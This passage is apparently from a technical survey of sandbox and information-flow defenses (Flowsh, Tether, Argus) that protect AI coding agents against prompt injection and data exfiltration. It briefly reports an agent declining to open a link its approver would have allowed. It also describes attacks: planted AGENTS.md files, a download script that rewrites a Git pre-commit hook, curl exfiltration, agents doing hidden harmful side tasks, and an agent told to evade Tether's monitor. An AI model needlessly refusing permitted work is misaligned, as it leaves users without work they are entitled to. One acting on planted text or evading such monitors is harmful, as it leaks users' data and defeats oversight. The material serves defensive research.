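4. When a program tries to contact a server, the proxy checks the policy and either forwards the request or refuses it.
5. The command's file changes go into a staging layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks them and either applies them or asks the user.
6. Flowsh returns the printed output with a label, and lists any servers it blocked.

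If the proxy refuses a request, the program gets an error and the command carries on. The agent can then ask for approval to contact that server and run the command again. The approval lasts for one command and covers only data with the label that caused the refusal.

For files, the user approves or rejects all of a command's changes together, even if only one of them breaks the policy. Kim and colleagues give the example of a command that renames a file and updates its name in a protected configuration file. If Flowsh kept the rename and dropped the update, the configuration would point to a file that no longer exists. But rejecting one bad change also discards the good ones, and the agent has to redo them.

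The monitor can also lose records, because it writes them to a buffer that a command could fill by opening many files quickly. Flowsh pauses the command when the buffer is 75% full and resumes it at 25%. If the monitor still loses a record, Flowsh assumes the command may have read any file on the computer and gives it the most restrictive label.

### The label of a command

Flowsh computes one label for the whole command:

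context label ⊔ argument label ⊔ labels of all files opened ⊔ labels of all servers contacted

The argument label applies only when the agent uses variables, as in FIDES, to pass a command some text that the main model hasn't read. The other labels cover every program the command starts, so a script can't lose a label by handing its work to another program.

Flume, the 2007 system for Linux, enforces its rules when a program reads something. According to Kim and colleagues, it blocks a program from reading a secret file while a public network connection is open, even if the program never uses the connection. Flowsh lets the program read the file and intervenes only if it then tries to send something.

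The policy in the researchers' tests had three rules:

- A command with any label may change files in the working folder or the temporary folder.
- Only a trusted command may change files anywhere else, or certain protected files inside the working folder, such as Git hooks and VS Code's task definitions.
- A command may contact a server if the command is trusted, if its data is public, or if the server is among the permitted readers of the data.

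As in FIDES, the last rule lets a trusted command send secrets anywhere. In *Tether*'s example of the copied inventory, Flowsh would correctly label the report as secret after the copy, but would still allow the upload if nothing untrusted had entered the session. The policy therefore protects against an attacker but not against a model that leaks the inventory by mistake. Kim and colleagues point out that removing the exception for trusted commands would catch such leaks, but would probably lead to more approval requests. They didn't test that version.

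### Labels stored with the file

Flowsh stores each label in the file's extended attributes, which are name and value pairs permanently associated with a file or folder (Linux man-pages, *xattr(7)*). These attributes belong to the inode, so the label remains when the file is renamed, a new session starts or the computer restarts. Kim and colleagues say this distinguishes Flowsh from Tether and ActPlane, whose papers don't describe how file labels persist after the monitor stops.

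A new file gets the final label of the command that made it. When a command changes an existing file, Flowsh joins the old label with the command's label, so an edit never makes a file less restricted. Commands can't change labels directly, because Flowsh discards any label they write and stores its own. File names can carry information too, so each folder has a separate label for the names inside it.

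A file with no stored label gets a default, which in the tests was untrusted and readable only by the user. This deals with part of the Downloads problem, in which an `AGENTS.md` file was on the disk before the agent started. Flowsh would treat that file as untrusted even though no monitor recorded its arrival. But agents often read such files with their own tools instead of the shell. Flowsh provides a library those tools can use to look up labels, but an agent that loaded `AGENTS.md` without using the library would treat the file as clean.

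### A download that runs in a later session

Suppose a user asks an agent to download a code-formatting script from a website. The next day, in a new session, the user asks the agent to format a project that only the engineering team may read. The script formats the code but also tries to change the project's pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. The table is based on the rules from the tests and assumes that the system's own programs are trusted and public.

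| Event | Inputs | Command's label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1: the agent downloads `format.sh` | Context (trusted, public); website (untrusted, public) | Untrusted, public | Save `format.sh` with this label |
| Session 2: the agent runs `format.sh` | New context (trusted, public); `format.sh` (untrusted, public); source files (trusted, engineering only) | Untrusted, engineering only | Run it and stage its changes |
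| Flowsh checks the source files | As above | Untrusted, engineering only | Within policy |
| Flowsh checks the hook | As above | Untrusted, engineering only | Breaks policy, so ask the user |

The second session starts with a clean context, and the command to run a formatter looks harmless. Flowsh catches the change to the hook because `format.sh` still has its untrusted label from the day before. The default for unlabeled files would have caught it too, but it would also have marked the script as readable only by the user, so the proxy would have refused to let it contact any website.

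If the user rejects the changes, they also lose the formatted code. Approving them installs the hook but doesn't remove its untrusted mark. When the agent later makes a commit, Git runs the hook and Flowsh treats the whole commit command as untrusted. But if the user commits from an ordinary terminal, Flowsh isn't involved and the hook runs unchecked, so it is important to stop the change to the hook when the script first makes it.

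The stored label also helps with files that nobody thought to protect. Flowsh lets an untrusted command change a project's `Makefile`, since the policy doesn't list it, but then labels the `Makefile` untrusted. When the agent next runs `make test`, Flowsh won't let that command change a protected file without approval. This would help against the kind of backdoor that AgentSpy missed.

### Order within a command

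Flowsh checks a network request against what the command has read so far. If `format.sh` contacts a server to look for updates before it opens any source files, its label is untrusted but public, so the proxy forwards the request. If it opens the source files first, its label includes the engineering restriction, and the proxy refuses the request. Before each check, Flowsh pauses the command and processes any waiting records, so a program can't get a secret out by sending it immediately after reading it.

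This works well for web requests, which the proxy can check one by one. Other programs may open a plain network connection and keep it open while the command reads more files. The guarantee against leaks depends on whether the proxy checks again before it forwards later data on such a connection, which Kim and colleagues don't explain.

Flowsh gives the files a command changes that command's final label, regardless of the order of reads and writes. Suppose a command writes a public summary and then opens a confidential contract. The summary can't contain anything from the contract, but Flowsh labels it confidential, and a later attempt to publish it may need approval. The researchers suggest that a reliable record of the order of file accesses would prevent some of these false alarms.

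Flowsh also raises false alarms because it treats opening a file as reading all of it, even if the program reads one line or none, and treats every input as affecting every output. An agent could avoid some of these alarms by splitting its work into separate commands. If it writes the summary in one command and opens the contract in the next, the summary stays public, because each command starts again from the context label.

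### The tests and the worst-case attacker

Kim and colleagues wrote 17 office-style "knowledge tasks", such as planning a week from a calendar and chat messages or comparing a private project with published research. Of these, 11 involve untrusted data and 14 involve confidential data. They simulated the email, calendar and GitHub services. They also used the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that contains no attacks. They ran every task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as an efficient model for everyday work.

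The security test has 19 attack cases, with instructions planted in the emails, web pages, GitHub issues and other untrusted inputs of the knowledge tasks. In 11 cases, the attacker wants to change a protected file that will run code later. In the other eight, the attacker wants to send confidential data to their own server.

Recent models ignore most injected instructions, as the Trajectory Labs comparison showed, so a useless defense can look excellent in a test. Flowsh's tests avoid this problem by assuming a *Byzantine adversary*, an attacker who chooses everything the model outputs once the planted text reaches it. This attacker can't alter the software that enforces the policy.

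*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same assumption to test agents that operate a web browser, and applied it to the quarantined model's answers as well. Between 53% and 73% of attacks, depending on the model, succeeded against SOPGuard, an earlier browser defense, while none succeeded against SPIDES.

This is the worst case for the model's behavior but not for the defense as a whole, because nobody searched for a weakness in the monitor or the proxy. Each of the 19 attacks had a fixed goal, and all eight thefts used `curl` to reach the attacker's server.

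The evaluation compared Flowsh with four alternatives. The *lax* sandbox allows everything. The *standard* sandbox is based on Claude Code's settings, with limits on writing files and a list of permitted websites. The *strict* sandbox allows no file changes and no network access except to public package repositories, from which programmers install code. *Naive* labeling uses a context label but treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and secret.

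### Results with an ideal approver

In the first setting, each system requested approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. A simulated approver rejected every action that the planted text had influenced and approved the rest. The table shows the results on tasks without attacks.

| Defense | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
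|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Naive labeling | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on the knowledge tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts human interventions only on completed tasks. A system can score well on this measure by failing the difficult tasks, as the strict sandbox did, so the approval counts mean little without the completion rates.

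The comparison with the lax sandbox favors Flowsh more than it appears to. A lax sandbox can't guarantee anything, so the researchers had it prompt the user before every shell command, including those that only read files. Real products such as Claude Code and Codex let many commands run without a prompt. They offer weaker guarantees than Flowsh, but a developer who switched from one of them to Flowsh would probably see a much smaller drop in prompts than 22.5 times.

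Terminal-Bench is also an easy case for Flowsh's policy. Its task files all started as trusted and public, so the confidentiality rule had little to protect. Of the 181 runs that Flowsh completed, only 29 needed any approval.

In the knowledge tasks, all 52 of Flowsh's approval requests on completed tasks came from tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data, at about 2.5 per completed run. The average of 1.2 requests therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and a user whose work always combines private files with web pages should expect at least twice as many.

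Flowsh failed six of the 51 knowledge runs in this setting, and in each one the agent itself chose not to take an action. For example, it didn't open a link in an untrusted GitHub issue, although the available approver would have allowed it.

### Results with no approver

In the second setting, Flowsh and naive labeling blocked anything they would otherwise have asked about, while the sandboxes allowed whatever their fixed rules permitted.

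| Defense | Knowledge tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| Naive labeling | 35.3% | 0 of 32 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

Each of the 19 attacks ran three times, and the counts exclude runs in which the planted text never reached a model. Flowsh completed the most tasks of the three defenses that stopped every attack. The 40 runs are repeats of at most 19 attacks, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of attacks. Flowsh's design is a stronger reason to expect it to stop an attack, as long as the labels are right and the monitor misses nothing.

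The agent completed more tasks with the standard sandbox than with Flowsh, and the sandbox let through only one attack, which wrote a VS Code tasks file and succeeded in all three runs. But the choice of attacks favored the sandbox, because the attacker always sent stolen data to their own server, which wasn't on the list of permitted websites. The list includes sites that host source code, where an attacker could open an account and have the agent upload the data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the standard sandbox doesn't prevent leaks over the network.

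Without an approver, Flowsh completed every run of the tasks that involve only trusted data or only public data. For tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data, it completed 6 of 27 runs (22.2%) without an approver and 21 of 27 (77.8%) with one. In most of the failed runs without an approver, it blocked a network request or a call to a tool server that needed approval.

These failures are hard to avoid with labels alone. Once a command has read both a stranger's web page and a private document, Flowsh can't distinguish a request the user wants from one the stranger planted. Many useful tasks for an office assistant involve reading both, so Flowsh does little to let an agent do them unattended.

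### Real approvers

No attack succeeded against any defense in the first setting because the approver was ideal. This was true even of the lax sandbox, which stopped nothing by itself. Real people are much worse at reviewing approval prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and they became less careful as they saw more prompts.

Flowsh should reduce approval fatigue. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which the planted text reached the model, Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack itself, so the user wouldn't already have approved a series of harmless requests. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The testers saw only the command's text, whereas Flowsh can list the protected files that would change and the servers that would receive data. Kim and colleagues write that nobody has yet verified whether this information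 leads to better decisions.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check actions closely.

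The evidence that information about effects helps is better when the approver is a model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's container before running each command in it. Caper then gives a second model a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If that model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. The main test had 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same command.

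Without the report, the approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless versions, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, these figures fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. A weaker approving model also blocked far fewer harmless commands with the report, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Such an approver could answer some of Flowsh's requests, but it would fall well short of the ideal approver used in the tests.

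### Background processes and overhead

Flowsh stops every program that a command started as soon as the command ends. Without this rule, a program left running could pass data to a later command without the monitor detecting it. But developers often start a web server with one command and test it with the next, which Flowsh doesn't support. This limitation caused 21 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, where Flowsh completed 26 fewer runs than the lax sandbox. Support for background programs might close much of the gap.

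The proxy also handles only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, so direct DNS lookups over UDP fail. This would probably have stopped the attack from 0DIN's repository, because its script fetched the harmful command from a DNS record. It would also break any legitimate program that needs such lookups.

In timing tests with simple commands, a shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds with Flowsh and 61 to 78 with the lax sandbox. Identifying the files the command had read and looking up their labels took most of the extra time. Over whole tasks, the agent took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens, partly because it needs extra instructions about labels and variables. For most users, this slowdown would matter less than the tasks that Flowsh can't complete.

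### Labels that someone has to set

Flowsh can only be as accurate as its starting labels, which the researchers set by hand for each knowledge task. They also labeled package repositories as trusted, because agents install packages constantly and would otherwise need approval much more often.

But anyone can publish to some of these repositories. If the agent installs a malicious package because it read a planted document, the document has already made the context untrusted, so Flowsh restricts what the package can do. If the model picks the same package by mistake in a clean session, Flowsh treats the package as trusted code and lets it change protected files and send secrets anywhere. If the malicious library in NVIDIA's demonstration had come from a trusted repository in a clean session, Flowsh would have labeled the `AGENTS.md` that the library wrote as trusted.

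The published settings give the default label, untrusted and readable only by the user, to every file that the researchers didn't label in advance. Taken literally, this would include system programs such as `cat`, and almost every command would be untrusted from the start. The results rule that out, so the prototype must treat system files differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Flowsh also gives each server a single label, which is too coarse for a site like GitHub, where a company's private code and a stranger's bug report come from the same address. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a partial solution, developed with GitHub, in which GitHub's tool server can label each result it returns. It marks content from public repositories as untrusted and public, and content from private ones as trusted and private. An agent that reads an issue through the tool server gets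 this finer label, but if it downloads the same issue with a shell command, Flowsh applies its single label for all of GitHub.

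## Tether, which infers what a command did and checks it against a verified policy

Flowsh gives each command one label, which covers everything the command opened or contacted. In November 2026, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities published *Tether*, which instead reduces a command to a list of actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Each action changes the stored labels in its own way, and a policy allows or denies it. Because the policy deals only with these actions, the researchers could prove mathematically that it rules out certain bad outcomes, but the proofs don't cover the step that produces the list.

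### From a command to a list of actions

Tether has two parts. The first, Isolate, runs the command and infers what it did. The second, a monitor, applies the policy. The researchers wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so their proofs are about the same code that makes the decisions.

1. Isolate runs the command in a staging layer and records its system calls with `strace`, a standard Linux tool.
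2. When the command tries to contact a server, a local proxy holds the request.
3. Isolate converts the system calls and the proxy's log into abstract actions.
4. The monitor checks each action against the policy and, if it allows the action, updates the labels.
5. If the monitor allows every action, Tether applies the file changes. If it denies one, Tether discards them.

The proxy forwards a held request once the monitor has allowed everything up to that point. A request can therefore leave the computer before the same command does something the monitor denies.

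The 11 abstract actions hide differences that don't matter to the policy. The command `cp a.txt b.txt`, a chain of `cat` commands, and a Python script that reads one file and writes the other all become `copy(a.txt, b.txt)`. Isolate also ignores the system files that every program reads at startup, as long as nothing has modified them.

The staging layer builds on the tool `try`. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that a language model wrote to clean up the script's own folder. If the user starts it from the wrong place, it deletes everything the user has permission to delete. With `try`, the user sees a list of the deletions and can discard them.

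Lamprou and colleagues built `try` to guard against accidents, and they explicitly exclude programs that deliberately work around it. Tether's attacker knows the policy and may choose every command the agent runs, so Tether's tracing and proxy have to close gaps that `try` could leave open. Tether still assumes that the attacker can't escape the sandbox or exploit a kernel flaw.

### The state and its update rules

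The monitor keeps a state with three parts, ⟨T, P, σ⟩:

- T is the *context taint*, Tether's name for the context label.
- P is the agent's privilege level, either User or Admin.
- σ is a map that gives the label of each resource, such as a file or a network host.

In the tests, the confidentiality part of a label is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and the integrity part is Trusted or Untrusted. T starts as Public and Trusted, and P starts as User. The starting labels in σ come from patterns written in advance, such as one that labels every file whose path ends in `/id_rsa` as Secret.

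| Action | When Isolate reports it | Effect on the state |
|---|---|---|
| `read(r)` | A command prints the contents of r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| `write(r)` | A command writes to r without having read a file | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| `copy(s, d)` | A command reads s and overwrites d | σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d), where loc(d) is a label on d's folder |
| `upload(s, h)` | A command reads s and sends data to host h | None |

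The write rule includes T because the model composed the text, and anything in its context may have influenced it. The copy rule leaves T out because the data goes straight from one file to the other. It also replaces the destination's old label, since the old contents are gone. If the agent overwrites a confidential report with a public template, the file becomes public, whereas in Flowsh an edit never makes a file less restricted. When a command appends to a file, Isolate counts the old contents as a source, so the old label still applies.

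An upload doesn't change the state, so the policy has to block a bad one before it runs. One of the paper's sample rules allows `upload(s, h)` only if the confidentiality part of T ⊔ σ(s) is Public or h is an approved host. Unlike Flowsh's policy, this rule stops the upload of the copied inventory even if nothing untrusted has entered the context. The drawback is that the user can't authorize a blocked upload just by asking for it, because someone has to change the policy or the label first.

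None of the 11 actions represents running an ordinary program, so a Tether policy can't refuse to start a script on the grounds that a stranger wrote it. It can only restrict what the script does. The shell has to read a script to run it, so by Isolate's rules the script is a source for whatever the shell then writes or prints. An untrusted script therefore passes its label to the files it changes, and to the agent's context if it prints anything.

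### Displaying a file and copying it

Suppose the agent's context and `scratch/status.txt` are public, while the inventory, `data/servers.csv`, is sensitive. The agent can display the inventory with `cat` or copy it to `scratch/backup.csv` with `cp`.

| | After displaying it | After copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Action that Isolate reports | `read` | `copy` |
| Context taint | Sensitive | Public |
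| Label of `scratch/backup.csv` | No such file | Sensitive |
| Upload `scratch/status.txt` | Deny | Allow |
| Upload `scratch/backup.csv` | No such file | Deny |

The two commands make similar system calls to open the inventory, read it and write its contents. But `cat` writes to standard output, which the agent's software returns to the model, while `cp` writes to a file and shows the model nothing.

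After the agent runs `cat`, the model could put a server's name into anything it writes, including the web address of its next request, so Tether blocks even the upload of a status report that was already on the disk. After `cp`, only the copy is dangerous, so the agent can keep working with everything else.

This distinction helps an agent only when it can do its work without looking at the data, and coding agents look at files constantly. T never decreases under the update rules. Sistla and colleagues left out declassification and endorsement because their policy didn't need them, though they say both would be easy to add. Without them, an agent that looks at one sensitive file can't upload anything to an outside host for the rest of its run.

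### Why reading and then writing counts as copying

If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes today's date to `b.txt`, Isolate reports `copy(a.txt, b.txt)`, even though `b.txt` contains nothing from `a.txt`.

Like any monitor of system calls, Isolate can't observe what a program does with its input. Wrongly inferring a copy may cause an unnecessary denial for the user, but missing one would leave sensitive data with a public label and make every later check on that file wrong too.

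Isolate keeps a list of the files each process has read, and passes the list to any process that receives that process's output. If a process has read one file when it writes another, Isolate reports a copy. If it has read several, Isolate reports a concatenation, and the written file gets the join of the labels of all the files read.

Researchers who trace attacks through system logs have long had this problem, which *HADES* (2024) calls *dependency explosion*. In a long-running process, every input seems responsible for every later output. A common remedy is to divide the process's activity into smaller units. Tether gets part of this benefit automatically, because each new command starts new processes with empty lists. It also counts only what a process has read so far. If a script writes a public summary and then opens a confidential contract, the summary stays public, whereas Flowsh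 would label it confidential.

The assumption still causes false alarms. When an agent searches the whole disk for a word with `grep -r`, the search opens every file it can, including secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having read them all, even if the search printed only one harmless line.

### Labels compared with a log of events

Amazon's policy engine Cedar evaluates each request in isolation. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's newer Dogwood adds rules about sequences of events, such as a ban on contacting outside parties after accessing confidential data. Dogwood checks a log of earlier events and doesn't keep labels on files. By default, its rules cover at most the previous 24 hours.

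A Dogwood policy that stops the agent from uploading a copy of the inventory needs one rule for a direct copy, another for a copy of a copy, and so on. If m different actions can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three such actions and up to four copies require 120 patterns, and none of them covers a fifth copy. A single broad rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template.

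Tether needs only one rule, however long the chain is. The researchers made this comparison by analyzing their own example, not by experiment. They couldn't run Dogwood on their benchmarks because its sandbox supports only a restricted shell.

### What the researchers proved

Sistla and colleagues proved four properties that hold for every policy in their language:

- Adding a rule that allows an action can't undo another rule's denial.
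- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can allow what the second denies.
- Rearranging the rules doesn't change any decision.
- A denied action leaves the state unchanged.

The third property, which the paper calls *order invariance*, concerns the order in which the rules are written. The order of the agent's actions still matters, since the agent may upload the report before copying the inventory over it but not afterwards.

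These properties spare policy authors some surprises, but a policy that allows everything has all four of them. The researchers therefore also proved seven facts about the 24-rule policy in their tests:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
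- Once it has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't use those exceptions either, except for cache files.
- Secret data goes only to local hosts, and sensitive data only to local hosts and the application's own services.
- No data goes to a blocked host.
- If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services.

Each fact holds for any sequence of allowed actions. Part of the first fact has a short proof. Only reading a file and receiving a reply from the network can change T, and the policy denies both if the data is secret. If T and the new data are each Sensitive or lower, so is their join. Therefore no allowed action can raise T to Secret, and neither can any sequence of them.

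The rest of the proof has to show that the labels follow the data as it moves. The researchers defined the movement of data separately from the labels, so the proof would fail if the agent copied a secret under another name and an update rule failed to label the copy. They used a language model to write the proofs and Lean to check them. When a proof fails, the model searches for a sequence of actions that breaks the rule.

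A monitor that observes only one run, as Tether does, can't rule out implicit flows, because that requires comparing runs with different secrets. The proof for LLMbda compares two runs, but it doesn't cover a real shell.

### What the proofs leave to trust

A theorem about `copy` is useful only if Isolate reports a copy whenever a command makes one. The researchers call this requirement the *semantic contract* and assume it in their proofs. They also have to trust the kernel, the tracing tool, the staging layer, the proxy and Lean.

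*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports tests of a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the verified code. They did find a bug in an unverified part of the program and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime bug in April. In July, Lean (2026) fixed an error in the proof kernel that let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. A proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger such an error. In Tether, mistakes are more likely in Isolate, because it has to interpret the many ways Linux programs can move data.

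The researchers tested Isolate by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on a large number of randomly generated inputs. Each test starts with a plan for moving labeled files around, such as "copy the inventory to a temporary file, copy that to the report, then upload the report". The fuzzer uses the plan in two ways:

1. It gives the planned actions directly to the monitor, which produces the correct decision and the correct final labels.
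2. It turns the plan into a real shell script, choosing a random method for each copy. Isolate runs the script and infers the actions, and the monitor judges those.

If the two decisions or the final labels differ, Isolate may have misread something. This is a good test because the correct answer comes from the plan, so nobody has to work it out by hand. But it covers only the copying methods the fuzzer's designers included, and the paper doesn't give the number of tests.

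The researchers also told an AI agent to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Together with the fuzzing, this exposed bugs in Isolate, and the share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero over three versions. The proofs about the policy didn't prevent the early failures, because the list of actions checked against the policy was incomplete.

The starting labels are another weak point. The published policy initially labels any file or host that matches no pattern as public and trusted, the opposite of Flowsh's cautious default. The `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads case would start as trusted unless someone had written a pattern for it. The defaults also label `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps hashed passwords, as Internal. The policy allows Internal data to go to any outside host that the task doesn't rule out. All seven theorems still hold because they concern only what follows from the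 labels.

### Results on two benchmarks

The tests used recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system administration tasks with four harmful side tasks, and LinuxArena has software engineering tasks in 10 simulated production environments with 81 harmful side tasks. In an attack run, the agent carries out one of these side tasks along with its ordinary work. The researchers replayed each run command by command inside Tether.

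For comparison, they gave the same runs to an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode, with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. They tested it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy included in its instructions.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
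| | Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode, default rules | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether blocked every attack and had a large lead on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with Tether's policy missed two attacks but interrupted only a third as many harmless runs as Tether. The table includes only runs that Tether can model, which favors Tether because a language model can assess any run.

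Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for changes to protected files not requested in the task, and seven were for contacting hosts not listed in it. The researchers consider these 57 denials correct. By that standard, the error rate is about 1%, and the remaining errors come from commands like `grep -r`. But some of the denied file changes were part of ordinary package installations, where a developer would probably see the denial as a mistake.

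When attacks are rare, even a 4.7% false-alarm rate means that most of the runs Tether blocks will be harmless. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, Tether would block that run and about 46 harmless ones.

The reported false-alarm rate may also be too low, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, and they describe no separate set of runs for the final test. They set each task's labels and permitted hosts without using information about the side tasks, but someone had to do this for every task, and a typical user might do it less carefully.

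A recorded agent can't respond to a denial, so replaying old runs also can't show whether a blocked agent would have found a harmless way to finish its task, or whether a blocked attacker would have found another route.

The attacks also differ from the planted files in the public incidents because the attacking agents had instructions to do harm. Tether only had to stop the harmful action, wherever the instruction came from. The tests are therefore good evidence about how Tether handles misbehaving agents, but weaker evidence that it can follow untrusted text from a web page to a command.

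Sistla and colleagues report that `strace` slowed their experiments considerably, but give no timings. For `try`, Lamprou and colleagues measured 165 milliseconds for a command that does almost nothing, and short commands took 1.7 to 8.3 times as long with tracing as they did normally. The researchers suggest replacing `strace` with a faster tracer based on eBPF.

### Runs outside the scope

A run was in scope only if the researchers could replay it from start to finish, every action ran in the foreground, and Tether could capture and model every action. These conditions excluded runs that used databases, background programs or outside services that the researchers couldn't imitate, as well as attacks that break no rule about where data may go.

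These exclusions removed a large share of the runs. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* (Kucukkurt and Elasky, 2026) describes a set of 550 harmless runs and 550 attacks. Tether's results cover 218 of the harmless runs and 199 of the attacks, or 38% of the total. The true share covered may be somewhat higher, because the Tether researchers may have started with fewer runs. They mention only 88 tasks, while the full set has 116.

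The researchers give percentages without counts for the runs outside the scope, and the total they are based on isn't clear. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require a judgment about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, use background programs or databases. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but can't yet follow data through them.

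Blocking all background programs and databases would stop the attacks that use them, but it would also interrupt developers whose agents start a web server or query a database. The false-alarm rates above don't include any such runs.

Attacks are harder to stop when detecting them requires a judgment about content, as when an agent puts malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. Tether's policy would probably allow the delay that Codex added in NVIDIA's demonstration, because the policy permits changes to ordinary project files even when the agent's context is untrusted. The researchers suggest pairing Tether with a language model that examines such changes, but any guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

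## Argus, which ties kernel-level taint to the user's request

With Tether, someone must list the permitted hosts for each task. Argus instead derives its permissions from the user's request, and a language model decides the cases the request doesn't settle. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Virginia Tech and North Carolina State University, describes the system and a new benchmark for testing it. Argus runs beneath the agent and needs no changes to the agent's code.

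### Permissions from the user's words

Argus first identifies what the user typed. It reads each request to the model just before encryption and compares the messages labeled "user" with what the agent received through its command line, its terminal or standard input, or a designated local socket. Only matching text counts as the user's, because some agent software also puts tool output in messages labeled "user". A planted `AGENTS.md` doesn't arrive through these channels, so it can't grant rights, even if the agent presents it to the model as a user message.

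A language model then reads only the matching text and lists the files and hosts named there. The agent may read any file on the list, but may change or delete one only if the request asks for that. Argus drops any listed file or host that doesn't appear word for word in the request, and any permission to change or delete that the request's wording doesn't support. The agent can also change files in its working folder, and an administrator can permit resources that users rarely name, such as package registries and temporary folders.

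The word-for-word check confirms that the words appear in the request, but it doesn't test whether the model understood them. A request that includes "do not edit config.yaml" contains the words "edit config.yaml", so the check would pass if the model mistakenly granted permission to edit the file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a related concern that when permissions are derived from natural language, a manipulated prompt can request more than the user intended. If a user pastes a stranger's bug report into the prompt, Argus treats the whole report as the user's own words.

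The idea of deriving permissions from the user's request is older than Argus. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) connects it to user-driven access control, in which a person's on-screen actions grant exactly the access they indicate. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes a policy generator that reads the request along with other context that developers have chosen to trust. More context can make the policy more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more places to interfere. Argus trusts very little context, so its permissions are hard to manipulate but often incomplete.

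### Three layers of judgment

Programs in the kernel compare each operation with the stored permissions, and most ordinary work passes at this point. If there is no match, a separate program outside the agent's control checks the operation in up to three layers:

1. **Exact match:** Argus compares the path as the command gave it with the file names in the request.
2. **Resolved path:** Argus follows any links, works out the file's full path, and looks up the rights for that file.
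3. **Auditor:** A second language model judges whether the operation fits the user's task. It can approve an operation only with a confidence of at least 0.7.

Suppose the user types "Summarize ~/docs/report.txt" and the agent tries to delete that file. The resolved path matches the one in the request, but the request authorizes only reading, so Argus sends the deletion to the auditor. In the paper's example, the auditor rejects it with 0.95 confidence because a summary doesn't require deleting the file.

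The auditor receives a structured record with the user's request, the operation, the chain of programs that led to it, and any sensitive files the agent has accessed. It doesn't receive the agent's conversation or the pages the agent read, so an attacker can't address it through a web page. File names and command arguments can still contain the attacker's text, and the auditor is instructed to treat any plea for approval there as evidence of an attack.

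### Holding a risky operation

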